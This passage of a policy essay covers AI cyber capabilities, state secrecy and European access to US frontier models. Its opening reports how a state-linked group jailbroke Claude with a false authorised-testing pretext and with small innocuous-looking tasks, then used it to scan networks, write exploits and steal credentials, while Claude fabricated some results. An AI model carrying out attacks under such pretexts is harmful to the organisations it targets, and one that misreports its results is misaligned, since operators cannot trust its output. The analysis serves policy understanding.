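A rival state can also use an American model without permission. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said it was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

According to Anthropic, human operators chose the targets and told Claude it was helping a security company with authorised tests. They divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data, mostly with ordinary open-source tools. The operators stepped in perhaps four to six times per campaign, for instance to approve moving from exploring a network to attacking it. Only a few of the attacks succeeded.

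Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, a figure that IAPS repeats. The figure is weak evidence of who was in charge, because an operator who picks the target and approves each stage may do a tenth of the work and still make every important decision. Claude also fabricated some results, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its output.

Security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing no internet addresses, file fingerprints or other traces that defenders could have looked for in their own networks. Without these, outsiders also couldn't check Anthropic's attribution of the attack to China. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening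 people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic and Meta both had something to gain from the argument, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Meta had published open ones.

Anthropic has the records of what Claude did, so its description of Claude's role deserves more trust than its claim about who gave the orders. The technical claims are also more plausible because newer models linked similar steps without human help in AISI's later tests.

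If Anthropic is right, the campaign also shows how a state benefits when its rivals use its companies' closed models. The group got past Claude's safeguards, but Anthropic could still monitor the group's activity and cut off its access. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers avoid both risks.

### What rivals assume about each other's secrets

States have a good reason to hide their hacking abilities. Bahrami and colleagues describe a "signaling paradox" in which a state that reveals how it could attack a rival also shows the rival what to repair. Unlike a missile, which still works after the enemy has seen it in a parade, an exploit stops working once the enemy learns of the flaw and fixes it. Concealment's main value for deterrence is therefore that it preserves a state's ability to strike back.

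Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) that a state can reveal a secret capability more safely if the other side can't easily counter it, or if the state has others like it. AI may weaken the case for concealment by helping states find new flaws quickly, so that they lose less by revealing one.

The argument for openness starts from the danger that states will misjudge each other. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), argued that states may fight because each has private information about its own strength and a reason to misrepresent it, so they can't agree on who would win. Ben Buchanan made a related argument in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that a state may hack a rival's network only to learn what attacks the rival is planning, but the rival can't tell from the intrusion whether the hacker is spying or preparing sabotage.

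Secrecy hides methods but doesn't stop rumours. A Chinese official who read both Senator Warner's claim about Mythos and the later correction wouldn't be able to tell which was right. A cautious planner in Beijing would prepare for Warner's version. American planners have the same problem when they guess what China's best model can do.

In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs taken by 1961 showed that it had very few. Similar fears about AI-enabled cyber capabilities are harder to check, because satellites cannot show what exploits a country has or how good its secret models are.

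States could reduce this uncertainty without giving away exploits. AISI publishes how often a model completes a simulated attack, so other governments can estimate what the model can do, but not learn how to defend against a particular operation. Governments could also publish rules on which systems an AI agent may never enter, and warn each other when an agent escapes from a test. A state that reveals its lead may prompt a rival to spend more, although a rival that expects the worst already has a reason to do so.

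### What Britain obtained and what the European Union waited for

Britain gained early access to models by building a body, AISI, that could test them well. Leading developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release. AISI has since tested Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, with Astra's safeguards off, so British officials could learn what the models could do without relying on the companies' reports.

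Testing a model doesn't by itself repair the software in British hospitals. The companies also made their promise voluntarily and could withdraw it. Britain has responded partly by trying to build an alternative through a £500 million fund for AI start-ups, according to ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*. The fund may help British companies, but it is small compared with the cost of training several generations of frontier models.

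In the spring, TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* reported that major US banks and the Pentagon had early access to Mythos Preview but EU institutions did not. OpenAI offered the EU its newest model. Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss Mythos at the European Parliament, citing short notice. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that in May, 30 members of the parliament from six political groups called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access.

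Anthropic had decided by 1 June to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The European Commission did not confirm that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 until 10 September, 101 days later. The US export controls explain at most 18 of those days, since they lasted from 12 to 30 June, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. By contrast, ENISA had access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release.

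ENISA got access to Mythos 5 five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when open-weight models might already have been catching up. It didn't get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The Next Web adds that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which safeguards were on, though these could change the results of any test.

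It isn't clear how much the EU's laws helped. Its rules for the riskiest general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August. In the spring, a Commission spokesperson had said that the Commission would use its new powers to get access to Mythos if necessary, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic agreed in principle before those powers applied, perhaps because it expected them. The Commission hasn't said whether the pressure worked.

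After the June export ban, allies learned that a company's consent may not be enough to secure access to its models. According to the German Marshall Fund, Washington imposed the ban after researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later found that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, so the ban cut off defenders' access even though the ability was not unique to Anthropic's models. When Mythos 5 returned on 30 June, it went first to approved US government organisations and Glasswing participants.

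The EU responded in July with an action plan of nine measures on testing models, gaining access to them and managing flaws. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* reports that the plan included no new legislation. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that the EU had little to offer beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access with American companies. That criticism seems fair for the short term, because the EU can't quickly build a model that would make negotiation unnecessary.

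CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members are mostly American companies, estimated that EU AI sovereignty would cost €115 billion over ten years, more than six times the EU's own upper estimate of €18 billion. Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of the French AI company Mistral, argues that Europe should pay for sovereignty because owners of closed models can raise prices or cut off access without notice. He would benefit if Europe took his advice, but the June ban supports his point.

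Some European governments are replacing American suppliers in their most sensitive work first. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace the American software company Palantir with a French supplier, and its German counterpart has also chosen a European alternative. Switching makes sense for data analysis, where good substitutes exist, but using a weaker model to find new software flaws could leave a country less safe.

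Allies also have some power over the United States. The German Marshall Fund points out that the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea control parts of the chip supply, so American export controls on AI can't work well without those countries' cooperation. But the US government can cut off access to a model in a day, whereas a ban on chip-making machines would take much longer to weaken the American companies that already own millions of chips.

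On 1 December, EU ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News's *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. The German Marshall Fund suggests the smaller step of a transatlantic working group to settle export-control disputes before they interrupt access. Such a group would help only if Washington agreed to consult it first.

### Whether the companies' lead spreads power

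Hacking ability spreads more widely when companies lead its development than it would under a classified government lead, because companies compete to sell their models. When Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the EU, OpenAI offered the EU its own model within weeks. A secret government programme would have no customers and no reason to make such an offer.

Open-weight models spread the ability further. CEPS (2026), a Brussels research institute, argues that one company's restraint works only until open models catch up, citing the best closed model's lead of only 3.3 per cent over the best open one on the Arena leaderboard. But Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, so a model with a small lead there could be much better at hacking. AISI's estimate of four to seven months is a better guide to how long the companies' lead lasts.

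The newest abilities remain limited to very few organizations. Anthropic and OpenAI built all the models that have completed the AISI ranges described here. The two companies' staff help decide which countries' defenders get access first, and voters can't remove them. The European Parliament, which represents about 450 million people, couldn't get Anthropic to attend a hearing.

Unequal access to computing power also concentrates power, even when models are open. A small country can download the same open-weight model as a large one, but if the large country can run it a hundred times as often, it will probably find more flaws. Open models therefore spread power mainly to states and companies that already own a lot of chips, and to criminals who need only one weak target.

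The companies' power has clear limits, however. They can delay a release, refuse a customer or set terms, but they have no legal right to attack anyone. The government can also override their decisions, as Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work and the June export ban showed. So far, the companies' lead has shifted more power from other countries to the United States than from the American government to the companies. Within the United States, the companies and the government share that power uneasily.

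The companies' proposals could strengthen that position. At a G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for an American-led coalition with binding safety rules, shared access to advanced models, and chip controls that shut out adversaries. Allies might get models sooner and more reliably, but they would have less reason to build their own. China would also have stronger grounds to assume that the coalition's best models were meant for use against it.

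How far power spreads depends on how long others wait for access. If only 50 organisations can use a model in April, an open model may match it by November, but by then the first model's maker will probably have a stronger one. A country that always gets access five months late can repair much of its software, but it will always face rivals and allies that have already used a better model.
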